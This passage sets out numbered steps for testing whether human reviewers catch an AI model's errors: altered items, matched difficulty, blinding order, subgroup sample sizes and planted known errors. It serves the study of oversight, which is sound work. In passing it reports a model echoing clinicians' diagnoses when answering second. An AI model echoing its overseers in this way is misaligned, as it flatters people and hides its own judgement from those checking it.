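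2. Collect ordinary items with correct answers from a source other than the reviewers. Make versions that remove the cue, versions in which it points to the wrong answer, and control versions with an equally large edit that leaves the cue alone. Ask separate people to confirm that the cues are recognisable and that the right answer hasn't changed.

3. Match the difficulty. Adjust the strength of each alteration in a pilot until it lowers the reviewers' accuracy by about the same amount, and keep scores away from both guessing and perfection. Repeat the comparison with strengths matched for the model, and retrain a copy of the model on altered items, if possible, to check for distribution shift.

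4. Record each reviewer's answer and confidence before showing the model's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-built software, recommends tracking how often reviewers actually do this. The model should not see the reviewer's answer either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

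5. Randomly assign some reviewers to see the model's answer first, as they might in practice, and others to see only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people who checked facts relied too heavily on an AI that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but less so when they saw only its search results and evidence. The random assignment shows whether the display itself causes missed errors.

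6. Count the four groups separately for each alteration and each important subgroup, such as types of lesion or groups of patients, because pooling can hide a difference. If reviewers catch about 80% of errors, measuring that share to within 10 points takes about 60 model errors, or 600 random items when the model is wrong on 10%. Each subgroup needs that many too.

7. Check the written predictions on fresh, unaltered items. If reviewers miss the expected errors more often than other errors of similar difficulty, the perturbation has identified a real weakness in the check. If they don't, the mismatch may matter only on artificial items.

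8. Set the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable number of false alarms before seeing the results, with stricter limits for errors that could cause serious harm. Once the arrangement is in use, plant occasional known errors among ordinary items, rarely enough that reviewers don't come to expect them, and repeat the full test whenever the model changes.
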